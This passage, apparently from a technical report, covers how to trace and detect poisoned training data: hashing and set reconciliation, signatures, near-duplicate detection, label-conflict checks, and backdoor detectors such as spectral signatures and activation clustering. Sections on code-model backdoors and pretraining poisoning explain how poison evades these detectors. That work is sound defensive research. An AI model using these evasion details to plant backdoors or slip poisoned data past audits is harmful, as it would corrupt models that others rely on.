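Alice sends Bob her table. He subtracts his counts from hers and XORs the other values, which gives the last column. Records 2 and 13 cancel out. Cell 1 has a count of 1 and the value 9, so only Alice has record 9. Bob removes it from cells 1 and 2, which leaves cell 2 with a count of 1 and the value 20, another record that only Alice has. Removing 20 from cells 2 and 3 leaves cell 3 with a count of −1 and the value 7, so only Bob has record 7. Once he removes 7 from cells 3 and 4, the table is empty and he has found every difference.

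A cell with a count of 1 can hold more than one record. *Directory Reconciliation* (2018) notes that records from both sides can share a cell and partly cancel in the count. For example, two records from Alice and one from Bob give a count of 1. Each cell therefore also contains a combined checksum, and Bob accepts a record only if it matches the checksum.

If the table has too few cells, Bob can recover nothing, and Alice has to build a larger one and send it all again. She can't choose the right size without knowing how many differences there are. *Practical Rateless Set Reconciliation* (Yang, Gilad and Alizadeh, 2024) solves this with a table that has no fixed size. Alice keeps sending new cells, the earlier ones stay valid, and Bob tells her to stop when he has decoded everything. On average he needs between 1.35 and 1.72 cells per difference, and close to 1.35 once there are a few hundred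 differences.

For 2,236 differences, that is about 3,000 cells. The table below assumes 48 bytes per cell, which is enough for a 32-byte hash, a checksum and a count.

| Method | Data sent to find 2,236 differences in 5.8 billion records | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full manifest | 186 GB | Size |
| Hash tree | Up to 3.3 MB | About 33 rounds of messages |
| Polynomials | 72 kB | Very heavy computation, and a limit agreed in advance |
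| Rateless table | About 145 kB | Each holder must process every hash |

That last drawback is minor. When reconciling 1,000 differences, Yang and colleagues' program processed 120 MB a second on one core of a 2016 processor. At that rate, 186 GB of hashes would take about 26 minutes. In tests on account data from the Ethereum blockchain, the program finished 5.6 times faster than the hash tree that Ethereum uses and sent less than a quarter as much data.

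These methods count an altered record as two differences, because each holder has a version the other lacks. The holders learn only which hashes differ, so they still have to fetch the records.

Alice's cells don't depend on what Bob has, so she can send the same ones to everyone. A maintainer could publish a single file of cells, and any holder could use it to compare their copy with the official version without contacting anyone. This would suit public datasets, whose maintainers rarely know who has copies, but no one seems to have reported doing this for training data.

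### Harmless differences that break the comparison

As the Iris example showed, two copies with the same records can have different hashes because of their row order or file format. Text encoding can also change the hash, since the letter "é" can be stored as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen but have different bytes. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the site automatically converts eligible datasets to Parquet, a format for tables, so the uploader's files and the converted ones can hold the same records but have no file hashes in common.

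One inserted record can cause many false differences. Ali and Cassioli built a hash tree in which every table cell's hash included its row number. When they changed individual cells, the tree identified exactly those cells. But inserting one row into a 20-row table made it flag 12 to 16 rows, depending on the column, because every later row had moved down by one.

To check whether two copies hold the same records despite differences in format or order, the holders put every record into a standard form and hash it separately. They agree on column order and names, character encoding, number format and label names. They leave out row numbers, then either sort the hashes or build a tree in which each branch covers the hashes that begin with the same bits. Yang and colleagues describe such trees, called Merkle tries. Inserting a record into one changes only the hashes on the path from that record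 to the root.

Leaving row numbers out of the hashes causes trouble when records repeat. In the faulty UCI copy of Iris, flowers 35 and 38 have the same measurements as flower 10, so all three have the same hash. Comparing the two sets of hashes would show two that appear only in Fisher's data and none that appear only in UCI's. The UCI copy would seem to be missing two flowers, when it actually has the wrong measurements for two. To detect this, the holders must also record how many times each hash occurs.

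The standard form also has to keep every detail that could matter. If it lowercases all text, two copies will match even if one has a backdoor trigger made of capital letters. It is safer to keep a hash of the original bytes as well. No standard form can make two lossy compressions of one photograph match exactly, so re-downloaded web images still need perceptual hashes.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) applies the idea to images and text during training. It hashes each image's raw pixel values instead of the encoded file, so the choice of lossless file format doesn't matter. It then adds up the hashes in a way that gives the same total in any order, because training programs usually shuffle their data. The samples come from several providers, so Sentry keeps a separate total for each one and compares it with the total that provider signed. Running this on a graphics processor was up to 180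 times faster than the ordinary method.

Such totals could also help with corrections. If a maintainer deletes 250 poisoned documents, they can subtract those documents' hashes from the old total to get the total that a correctly cleaned copy should have. Anyone with a copy could then compare totals to check that they had deleted the right documents and nothing else.

### Identical copies can both be poisoned

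A matching hash shows that two copies are the same, but not that either is clean. If the data was already poisoned when the maintainer computed the manifest, every faithful copy will pass the check, and a copy with the poisoned samples removed will fail. If a hundred mirrors all come from the same upload, their matching hashes are no better evidence that the data is clean than a match from one mirror.

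*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, warns that users can't assume web-scale datasets are clean. It advises them to check the content for malicious or inaccurate material as far as possible before taking a dataset in, and to sign it digitally when they do. This order is sensible, but checking the content is much harder than hashing it.

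### What a signature adds

An attacker who can replace a dataset's files on a server can often replace the manifest too. A digital signature guards against this. The publisher computes it from the manifest with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the secret key, the attacker can't make a valid signature for a changed manifest.

According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a valid signature on a model guarantees that nobody altered the files between the signing and the check. The same method would work for datasets. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and checking just before use, because an insider could alter the files before the signing or after the check. The signature doesn't guarantee quality. Users have to decide whether they trust the signer, and can withdraw that trust if a signed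 claim turns out to be false.

A careless or dishonest publisher can sign poisoned data, and the signature will be valid. Ali and Cassioli leave the problem of malicious owners to future work. They record the roots of their trees on a public blockchain, where nobody can change them. But anyone can register a root there, so users still have to get the real owner's address elsewhere, such as from the organisation's website.

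A valid signature also doesn't show that a copy is current. If a maintainer signs a dataset, later finds 250 poisoned documents in it and signs a cleaned version, the signature on the old version remains valid. Someone who downloads the old files from a mirror can confirm that the right maintainer signed them and that nobody has changed them since, but needs a list of current versions or a withdrawal notice to learn that they are out of date.

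Signing only part of a release leaves the rest open to attack. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on models that succeeds when the publisher signs the model's main files but not its templates and settings. Signing the whole bundle and checking it at the time of use would stop the attack, but publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely do so. A dataset with signed images and an unsigned label file would have the same weakness.

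The NSA guidance recommends that publishers sign the original data and that anyone who later changes it sign the revision. An auditor who finds a bad sample could then see which revision introduced it and who was responsible.

### What platforms and tools offered in 2025 and 2026

Hugging Face has the most convenient check. Its command "hf cache verify" compares a user's local files with the platform's checksums for a chosen version and lists any that don't match. By default, missing or extra files trigger only a warning. Each dataset on the platform is a repository in Git, a version-control system, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Git identifies each version by a hash that depends on all its files, so a paper that gives this hash identifies its data precisely.

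Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, also uses hash trees. It divides files into chunks at points determined by their content, so an insertion normally changes only the chunks near it. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) explains that a downloader can recompute a file's hash from its chunks' hashes. A draft technical standard, IETF's *XET* (2025), requires every program that follows it to produce identical chunks and hashes from the same input. Two people with copies of a large file could therefore compare these hashes to find where the copies differ, but not if one of them had sorted the rows or converted the format.

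Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets, has a field for each file's SHA-256 hash. Google Research's *Croissant* lists Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML among the platforms that support the format. The field is optional, but MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) strongly recommends it for datasets with numbered versions. It recommends leaving out a file's hash until the file is final. The specification's first example gives "sha256" values of 32 characters, half the correct length.

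NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a program that checks the Croissant files researchers submit with new datasets. The program's page lists four tests, including whether the file follows the format and whether records load in a reasonable time. None of the four compares the data with its hashes.

Signing is further along for models than for datasets. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of an open-source library for signing models in April and named datasets as a future goal. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a format that puts one signature on a manifest of all the files in a bundle, which can include datasets. CoSAI wrote in September that the approach could extend to datasets "once the software components are in place". NVIDIA signs every model version in its catalogue,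 but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to set up signature checks on downloaded models by hand.

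## Recognising the same sample after it has been altered

If a maintainer publishes the SHA-256 hash of a poisoned photograph, others can use it to find unaltered copies of the file, but not versions that someone has cropped or converted to another format. A poisoned document can likewise go unnoticed in a derivative dataset after someone corrects a spelling mistake in it.

To find altered copies, an auditor needs a similarity measure that changes little when the sample does, and a cut-off above which two samples count as the same. Any cut-off is likely to miss some altered copies and match some unrelated samples.

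### Text with small changes

The usual method for recognising altered copies of a text is MinHash, which Broder published in 1997. *SEDD* (2025), which presents a faster way to remove duplicates on graphics processors, describes MinHash combined with a step called banding as a standard approach.

MinHash compares documents by their shingles, which are overlapping runs of words or characters. With runs of two words, the sentence "the records must be kept for one year" has seven shingles, from "the records" to "one year". Changing the ending to "two years" replaces two of them. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in either. The two versions of this sentence share five of nine different shingles, so their similarity is 5/9, or 0.56.

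A single change lowers the similarity much less in a long document. A document of 1,000 words has 996 five-word shingles, and replacing one word in the middle changes five of them, so the similarity is 991/1,001, or 0.99. But replacing every fifth word changes every shingle, so the similarity is zero even though 80% of the words are the same.

Calculating this for every pair of documents would take too long, since a billion documents form about 500 quadrillion pairs. MinHash narrows the search as follows:

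1. Apply a hash function to every shingle in a document, which gives each shingle an effectively random number, and keep only the smallest number.
2. Repeat this with other hash functions, for example 100 in total, to get a list of 100 numbers for each document.
3. Divide the list into b bands of r numbers each.
4. Compare two documents further only if they agree on every number in at least one band.

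Every shingle that occurs in either document is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the two documents have the same smallest number only if they share that shingle. The chance of this equals their Jaccard similarity, s. They therefore agree on a whole band with probability sʳ, and on at least one band with probability

P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

The table compares 20 bands of five with the setting that *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses to remove near-duplicates from multilingual web text merged from several sources.

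| Jaccard similarity | Chance of a match, 20 bands of 5 | Chance of a match, 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Over 99.99% | 99.96% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.1% |

Longer bands produce fewer false candidates but miss more real matches. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* then estimates each candidate pair's similarity from the full list of numbers and keeps only pairs above 0.8. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) also checks how many edits would turn one document into the other.

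Someone who removes duplicates to save computing time loses little by missing 8% of the pairs at a similarity of 0.8. An auditor looking for copies of a known poisoned document should prefer the looser setting and check the extra candidates. With only one document to look for, the auditor can also skip the banding and compare that document directly with every other one.

### What MinHash matches wrongly or misses

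*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes MinHash as very good at finding documents made from a template, such as licences that differ only in the names. That is a drawback when the small difference matters. A program that removes near-duplicates would probably treat the one-year and two-year versions of the French directive that Gracia examined as the same document and keep only one. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* keeps a single document from each group of matches, but similarity alone doesn't show which one is correct. An auditor can use the same match to compare the two versions.

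MinHash will almost never match two long, unrelated pages that contain the same short poisoned passage. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged 37.5 words. Two unrelated 1,000-word pages with the same comment of that length share only about 2% of their shingles.

A suffix array can find repeated passages, but only if their wording is identical. It lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so repeated passages end up next to each other. The auditor has to set the minimum match length low enough to include a short comment.

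According to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), the team building this 1.6-terabyte multilingual dataset first looked for duplicates with SimHash, which gives each document a short fingerprint and counts the bits on which two fingerprints differ. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) notes that SimHash takes much less storage than MinHash but generally performs worse. In ROOTS, SimHash wrongly matched long documents, because two long texts tend to use many of the same words. The team therefore stopped using it to delete documents of more than 6,000 characters and searched those for long shared passages instead.

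### Reworded text

Graf and colleagues found that false claims often survive paraphrasing. A paraphrase shares few shingles with the original, so an auditor has to compare their meanings. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text or image. Items with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so an auditor can look for the embeddings closest to that of a known bad sample.

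How well embeddings identify an altered text depends heavily on the model and the similarity cut-off. In *DIPBox*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2026) altered about 30% of the words in a dataset of news articles by inserting words, deleting them or replacing them with synonyms. They then compared BERT embeddings to match each original article with its altered copy. With a strict cut-off, they matched 8.4% of the articles after deletions and only 0.2% after insertions or synonym replacements. Models trained on the altered articles still reached over 99% of the original model's accuracy. A looser cut-off would have found more matches, and a model designed to recognise paraphrases might have too.

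Loosening the similarity cut-off brings in texts that are about the same thing but make different claims. "Boeing is safer than Airbus" and "Airbus is safer than Boeing" contain the same words, and an embedding model may place them very close together. The same can happen with a correct and an incorrect answer to one question, or with photographs of two similar dogs. An auditor who deleted everything near a poisoned claim could also delete the clean documents that contradict it. Embeddings are therefore better for making a shortlist, which a person or another program then checks claim by claim.

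### Perceptual hashes for images

The simplest perceptual hash is the average hash. A program shrinks the picture to a small grid and records a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for the rest. The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ. Compressing or resizing a picture changes few bits, so an auditor treats pictures whose hashes are a small distance apart as likely copies.

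The choice of hash can greatly affect how accurately duplicates are detected. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) compared two hashes on a test set of aerial photographs with roughly 7,500 duplicates. The average hash missed 218 of them and wrongly matched 664 others. The other, pHash, which records broad patterns of light and dark, missed two and made no wrong matches. On two real datasets of aerial photographs, though, the researchers still found false matches.

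### Duplicates among 565,000 medical scans

The largest study of this kind in medical imaging is *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, November 2026), led by the German Cancer Research Center. The researchers collected 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and searched them for duplicates. Developers increasingly merge such datasets to train large models, and the resulting collections have grown from about a thousand scans in 2020 to 300,000 or more.

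The researchers adapted the average hash to three dimensions. Their program resamples each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 points and finds the median brightness. It then records a 1 for each point brighter than the median and a 0 for each of the others, which produces a hash of 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes. Nobody can read a patient's details from the hash, and comparing two hashes doesn't require the original scans. The researchers counted two scans as duplicates if their hashes differed in at most 100 bits, or 2.4%.

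Checking every pair of scans would have taken about 160 billion comparisons, so they used an index that finds each scan's likely nearest neighbours. To test the index, they ran a full search for 50,000 scans. Of these, 5,552 had a match in another dataset, and the index found the closest match for 5,539.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Duplicate pairs from the hash alone | 56,051 |
| Of these, pairs with identical hashes | 44,727 |
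| Further pairs from adjusted searches and manual tracing | 62,436 |
| All duplicate pairs | 118,487 |
| Scans with at least one duplicate | 64,888 |
| Scans left after removing duplicates | 524,250 |

Removing the duplicates reduced the collection by 7.2%. There are more pairs than duplicated scans because four copies of one scan make six pairs. The 64,888 scans appear to come from about 24,250 originals, an average of 2.7 copies each.

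The standard search found 47% of the known duplicate pairs. The researchers found the rest through work tailored to particular datasets. For some, they adjusted the brightness range before hashing, and for others they traced by hand which datasets had used the same scans.

Kirchhoff and colleagues counted the 782 datasets from OpenNeuro, a site for sharing brain scans, as a single dataset when checking for overlap. Of the resulting 253 datasets, 136 shared at least one scan with another. The largest cluster contained 107 datasets, connected by shared scans either directly or through other datasets.

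LiTS is a dataset of liver scans that another project also released under a different name. Two later datasets, CT-ORG and AbdomenCT-1K, include scans from LiTS, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 includes both of these later datasets. A damaged LiTS scan could therefore enter AbdomenAtlas twice, once through each dataset. AbdomenAtlas's makers would have to know the history of both datasets to realise that the two copies were the same scan.

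### How many duplicates the hash missed

Kirchhoff and colleagues checked 5,000 pairs by eye, each a scan and its closest candidate. Of the 1,000 pairs within the 100-bit limit, 989 were real duplicates. Of the 4,000 outside it, 974 were duplicates the search had missed. The researchers had chosen a strict limit so they could trust the matches, and they describe their total as a lower bound.

The 974 include many pairs that are not strictly copies. Some show the same patient at different stages after an injection of contrast dye, and others come from one scan that the machine's software processed in two ways. These pairs still matter if a developer trains on one image and tests on the other. They matter less to someone tracing a damaged file, because the damage may affect only one of the two images, although a wrong diagnosis for the patient could affect both.

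Cropping was another common reason for missed duplicates. The researchers altered 883 scans in a controlled test and compared each with its original.

| Alteration | Still within 100 bits of the original | Scans closer to their own altered version than to any other |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the brightness range | 96.2% | 880 of 883 |
| Cropping two points from every side | 8.7% | 875 of 883 |
| Adding two points to every side | 7.8% | 845 of 883 |
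| Limiting the brightness range and cropping | 8.5% | 876 of 883 |

Limiting the brightness range rarely changes which points are above the median. Cropping shifts the grid slightly relative to the body, which changes many points near the edges of organs. Someone could therefore hide a copied scan from this search with a crop too small to notice.

Even after cropping, though, the right scan almost always had the closest hash, so the fixed distance limit caused most of the misses. An auditor looking for a few known bad scans could therefore check the closest candidates by eye, whatever their distance. That would be too much work for half a million scans, because every scan has a closest neighbour even if it has no duplicate.

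### Which dataset came from which

A match shows that two datasets contain the same image, but not how it got there. Either dataset may have got it from the other, or both may have got it from a third. Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that removing duplicates after a merge is therefore no substitute for records of where the data came from.

Shared images alone don't show which dataset copied from which. In a smaller study, Dong and colleagues compared eight brain-tumour datasets on Hugging Face and found that one of them, with 447 images and a licence forbidding derivatives, shared many images with others. Their introduction suggests that people had repackaged it into four other datasets. Their detailed account suggests instead that its own uploader had taken images from existing datasets, since it was the most recent upload. Even the upload dates don't settle the matter, because all the datasets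 could have used an older source.

Kirchhoff and colleagues propose a standard record called MAP (Metadata for Aggregation and Provenance), which the makers of a collection would publish with it. For each source dataset, the record gives:

- its name and identifier
- whether the collection uses all of it or only part
- how the two are related, for example whether the collection is a subset or a new version of the source

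It also lists the processing steps, any known or suspected overlaps, and whether and how the makers removed duplicates. Each entry in effect adds an arrow to the reuse graph. People building a collection from datasets with MAP records could find shared sources by reading those records before merging.

The record is a short machine-readable file, and the researchers offer a website that helps people fill it in. The site also lets users compare hashes of their own scans with about 526,000 hashes from public datasets, without uploading the scans. This comparison can help with older datasets that have no record, but it finds only overlaps the hash can detect.

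MAP describes datasets, not individual scans, so someone who learns that a LiTS scan is damaged could use it to list the collections to search but would still have to find the scan in each one. Hospital files in the standard DICOM format have a unique identifier for each image, which would make this easy, but people often lose or delete these identifiers when they convert files or remove patients' details. The researchers recommend keeping the identifiers where possible, and MAP could be extended to include them. MAP also relies on dataset makers to know their sources and report them honestly, so it won't expose a dataset whose uploader wants to hide its origin.

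### Detecting a dataset made from another

Dong and colleagues presented DIPBox in June 2026 to help owners find unauthorised versions of their data. An auditor could use the same tests to look for undeclared derivatives of a poisoned dataset. DIPBox covers three ways of disguising a copy: altering every sample, mixing some of the samples with other data, and training a generator on the data to produce new samples like them.

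An auditor with the original dataset and a model trained on it can take up to four measurements.

| Measurement | What the auditor compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Share of selected original samples with a close counterpart in the suspect dataset | Part of the suspect dataset |
| Distribution | Average outputs of many random, untrained networks on each dataset | Part of the suspect dataset |
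| Output | Answers of the two models to samples that the original model finds hard | Permission to query a model trained on the suspect dataset |
| Gradient | How strongly each of those samples would change each model in further training | The suspect model's internal numbers |

The output and gradient measurements work because a model usually responds differently to samples it has trained on than to new ones. If two models respond similarly to unusually hard samples, both may have trained on them. The distribution measurement doesn't need matching samples because it compares whole datasets.

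The auditor sets a threshold by measuring the distance from the original to several datasets known to be independent and taking 90% of the smallest distance. A suspect dataset whose distance falls below the output or gradient threshold counts as an altered or mixed copy. If it is above both of those thresholds but below the distribution threshold, it counts as the product of a generator.

Dong and colleagues compared DIPBox with six earlier methods on 77 disguised versions of CIFAR-10 and FairFace, a dataset of faces. DIPBox detected all 77, and the best earlier method detected 48. None of the earlier methods detected any of the 20 versions made by generators.

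These tests also show the limits of looking for individual samples. The sample measurement found counterparts for 99% of the selected CIFAR-10 images and all of the selected FairFace images after JPEG compression, but for none in either dataset after the researchers added random bright and dark dots. It also found almost no counterparts in datasets made by generators, which contain new images.

Detecting every disguised copy means less if the method also flags independent datasets as copies. The comparison with earlier methods reports only detection rates, but a separate test measured false alarms. For each of four tasks, the researchers took three independent datasets, treated each in turn as the suspect, and used the other two to set the thresholds. DIPBox wrongly flagged five of the 12. A stricter threshold, at 80% of the smallest distance, reduced this to three but would have missed three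 of the 16 generator-made datasets in another test.

The small number of datasets for comparison is part of the problem. Suppose a dataset was not copied from the original but resembles it about as much as the reference datasets do. With two reference datasets, it has a one-in-three chance of being closer to the original than both. With 19, the chance would be one in 20 for each measurement, and setting the threshold below the smallest distance would reduce it further. But Dong and colleagues surveyed 26 public datasets and found few that covered the same task with the same categories.

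Datasets with a common source are also hard to separate. Two of the independent datasets for CIFAR-10 came from ImageNet, whose makers collected pictures from the web in a similar way. As a result, the CIFAR-10 threshold for the distribution measurement was only 1.49, and the generator-made versions scored between 1.13 and 1.47. For FairFace, the generator-made versions scored at most 2.68 against a threshold of 8.37, a much wider margin.

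A dishonest uploader can also defeat some of the measurements. Removing the hardest 30% of FairFace before training prevented the output and gradient measurements from detecting the copying, but lowered accuracy somewhat. Offering a preview with images from only one category defeated the distribution measurement. Dong and colleagues describe a positive result as technical evidence that needs human review. It gives someone tracing poison a reason to inspect a dataset, but doesn't show whether the uploader used the poisoned samples.

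### One sample with two labels

Once an auditor has matched samples across datasets, they can compare the labels. If one dataset labels a recording "hungry" and another labels the same recording "discomfort", the auditor can find the conflict only by matching the two copies, because each dataset looks consistent by itself.

*How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) found 349 groups of identical files with different labels in public recordings of infants, where the labels describe what the baby seemed to need. An exact hash of the audio alone was enough to match the files in each group. Hashing each recording together with its label is useful for detecting labels that changed between two copies, but here it would have made the matching recordings look unrelated.

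At least 291 of the 349 groups had "hungry" as one of the two labels.

| Conflicting labels | Groups | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort and hungry | 87 | 348 |
| Too cold or hot and hungry | 86 | 344 |
| Belly pain and hungry | 61 | 244 |
| Burping and hungry | 57 | 228 |

The conflicts are concentrated on one label, and every pair in the table averages exactly four files per group. This looks more like the result of someone copying or naming whole folders than of people disagreeing about individual recordings, which would probably have produced a more varied pattern. According to the study, some conflicts come from repackaging or folder names, and others may come from people relabelling the same recordings.

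Conflicts can also arise within one dataset, often because it combines several sources. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) examined 5,318 photographs of the inside of the eye. Of these, 942 belonged to 464 groups of identical photographs with more than one diagnosis, and 167 of the groups were labelled both "glaucoma" and "healthy". The researchers deleted all 942. This changed the balance between diseases, because it removed 35.8% of the photographs labelled as myopia but only 3.9% of those labelled as diabetic retinopathy.

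Ordinary duplicate removal can leave behind copies of an image that have conflicting labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes earlier research that found groups of duplicate images in which every image had a different label. The dataset's makers had apparently removed duplicates only within each category, assuming that copies of an image would always have the same label, so the contradictory copies remained. Removing duplicates across all categories would have hidden the problem, because keeping one image from each group also means keeping only one label and discarding the evidence of a disagreement. It is therefore safer to compare labels before deleting anything.

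An auditor needs similarity matching to find conflicts between copies that are not identical. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) reports pairs of skin photographs that differed in cropping, lighting or resolution. Some pairs had different diagnoses, and some had skin-tone labels as much as four steps apart.

Conflicting labels can both be correct. A baby can be both hungry and uncomfortable, for example, and one review of ImageNet found that over 21% of the images it examined fitted more than one category.

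Comparing copies can also expose some deliberate poisoning. The patch in an attack like BadNets changes an image's exact hash but probably only a few bits of its perceptual hash. An auditor with a clean copy from another dataset could therefore match the two and see that the label and one corner of the picture differ. If the attacker leaves the label alone, the only sign is a slight difference between the pictures, which an auditor could easily mistake for compression.

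## Telling poisoned samples from clean ones

Comparing copies of a dataset reveals poison only if at least one copy lacks it. If the poison was already in the source that every copy came from, the copies all match, and an auditor has to examine the content of the samples.

Researchers have developed four main kinds of test for this, and each relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to break.

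| Test | What counts as suspicious | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Label checking | A label that differs from a model's prediction | The poison hasn't taught the model the false label |
| Internal representations | A sample that a model represents unlike others with the same label | Poisoned samples differ from clean ones in a shared and noticeable way |
| Influence | A sample that pushed the model towards a suspect output | The auditor already knows a suspect output |
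| Tests with a guarantee | An input for which clean and suspect data give incompatible answers | The attack works well, and the auditor has some clean data |

### Labels that differ from a model's prediction

Northcutt and colleagues published the best-known method of checking labels, confident learning, in 2021. As *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) explains, it uses predictions from models that haven't trained on the sample in question:

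1. Divide the data into, say, four parts, and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other three.
2. For each class, find the average probability that the models give it on samples with that label. This is the class's threshold.
3. If a sample's probability for a class exceeds that class's threshold, treat the class as the sample's likely true label. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable.
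4. Count how often each label occurs with each likely true label, and use the counts to estimate how many labels are wrong.
5. Flag that many samples, starting with those whose given labels the models find least probable.

Confident learning can miss most labeling errors even when nobody is trying to hide them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reviewed 40,000 scanned pages and found that 11.8% had wrong or doubtful labels. With its default settings, confident learning estimated an error rate of 2% to 6%, depending on the model, and found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Flagging every page whose predicted type differed from its label found 24% to 38% of them, but at most about half of those flags were correct.

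Confident learning is also slow. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), it took about 23 minutes on a graphics processor to train four extra models, while a new audit that uses only the finished model checked 5,000 samples in 14 seconds. The audit also separated wrong labels from right ones better when the errors followed a pattern, as an attacker's label changes might.

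Backdoors are harder to detect with this test. Suppose 250 images have the same patch and the same false label. Each of the four models trains on about 188 of them, learns to connect the patch with the label, and predicts that label for the other 62. The predictions match the false labels, so the program flags none of the images. The test is likely to do worse against more effective attacks.

An auditor can reduce this risk by using a model trained on other data. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) used two large language models to look for wrong answers in standard benchmarks. But most of the text used to train language models has no labels to check.

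### Unusual internal representations

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, before producing an answer. In 2018, Tran, Li and Madry proposed looking for poison in these numbers, a method called spectral signatures. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, set out the steps. The auditor trains a model on the suspect data, takes the representations of all samples with one label, and subtracts their average from each. The auditor then finds the leading singular vector, v, which is the direction in which these centred representations vary most. Each sample x gets the score

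τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

where R(x) is its representation and R̄ is the average. The auditor removes the samples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones.

In a small example, ten images are labelled "cat", and each is represented by two numbers. Four clean images are at (0, 1), four more are at (0, −1), and two poisoned images are at (5, 1) and (5, −1). The average is (1, 0). After the average is subtracted from each image, the squares of the first numbers add up to 40 and those of the second numbers to 10, so v, the direction of greatest variation, lies along the first axis. Each image's score is the square of its first number after the subtraction, which is 1 for the clean images and 16 for the poisoned ones.

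Suppose instead that the second number is 3 or −3 for every image. Its squares add up to 90, so v now points along the second number, and all ten images score 9. The poison is unchanged, but the scores no longer reveal it because the ordinary variation among the cats is larger.

Rare poison is easy to hide in this way. If a share ε of the samples is shifted by a distance d, the shift adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. With 250 poisoned documents in a million, d would have to be about 63 times the largest standard deviation among the clean documents before the poison determined the top singular vector v. Using several singular vectors reduces the distance required, because the poison then has to stand out in only one of the leading directions.

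Le and colleagues tested 28 settings of the method against nine attacks on models that summarise code. Without a defence, every attack succeeded every time. The setting that earlier studies used stopped all three attacks at a poison rate of 1%. The table shows attack success rates after removal at higher poison rates.

| Trigger | Poison rate | Usual setting | Best of 28 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
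| Fixed piece of code | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed piece of code | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Randomly varied code | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Randomly varied code | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Code adapted to each sample | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Code adapted to each sample | 10% | 39% | 14% |

No setting was best against every attack. Using more singular vectors worked better at the 1% poison rate, consistent with the calculation above, and using fewer worked slightly better at 5% and 10%. The researchers could pick the best setting because they knew the attack, but a real auditor wouldn't know it.

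Success at 1% also didn't carry over to a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder. The fixed trigger still worked every time after removal with both settings tested, although more than 99.9% of the remaining samples were clean. In the main experiments, the share of the remaining data that was clean was a better guide to whether an attack still worked than the share of poisoned samples removed, which was a poor one. This makes sense if a backdoor needs only a certain number of poisoned samples, since removing most of them may still leave enough. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) also found spectral signatures ineffective at extremely low poison rates.

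Activation clustering, another method from 2018, records the activity in a network's last hidden layer and divides the samples into two groups, with the aim that one will contain the poisoned samples. It forms two groups even when no samples are poisoned. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested the method on clean data with three models and four ways of forming the groups. In the worst case, it classified 61% of the samples as poisoned.

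Improta's poisoned samples had no trigger. Each paired an ordinary request with insecure code that did the same job as the secure version. Neither method found them reliably. With 5% of the data poisoned, spectral signatures caught at most 28% of the poisoned samples, and at most 14% of the samples they flagged were actually poisoned.

Some poison is much easier to find. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes an attack on language model pretraining in which the researchers made no effort to disguise the poisoned text. An ordinary quality classifier rated all of it low quality, so a developer filtering for quality would have removed it without looking for poison.

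### Influence on a suspect output

An auditor who sees a model behave suspiciously can try to trace the behavior to particular training samples. Influence methods estimate how much each sample contributed to an output, because retraining the model without each sample in turn would take too much computation. Koh and Liang brought the idea to modern machine learning in 2017.

A later method, TracIn, uses saved versions of the model from different points in training, called checkpoints. It estimates the influence of a training sample z on a suspect output z′ as

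I(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′)

Here wₜ is the model at checkpoint t, ηₜ is the training step size at t, and ∇ℓ is the direction in which the model's error on an example rises fastest. If the directions for z and the suspect output are similar, a training step on z also made the suspect output more likely. The auditor adds up the results over all the checkpoints and inspects the samples with the highest totals. This method requires the checkpoints, which few people outside the developer have.

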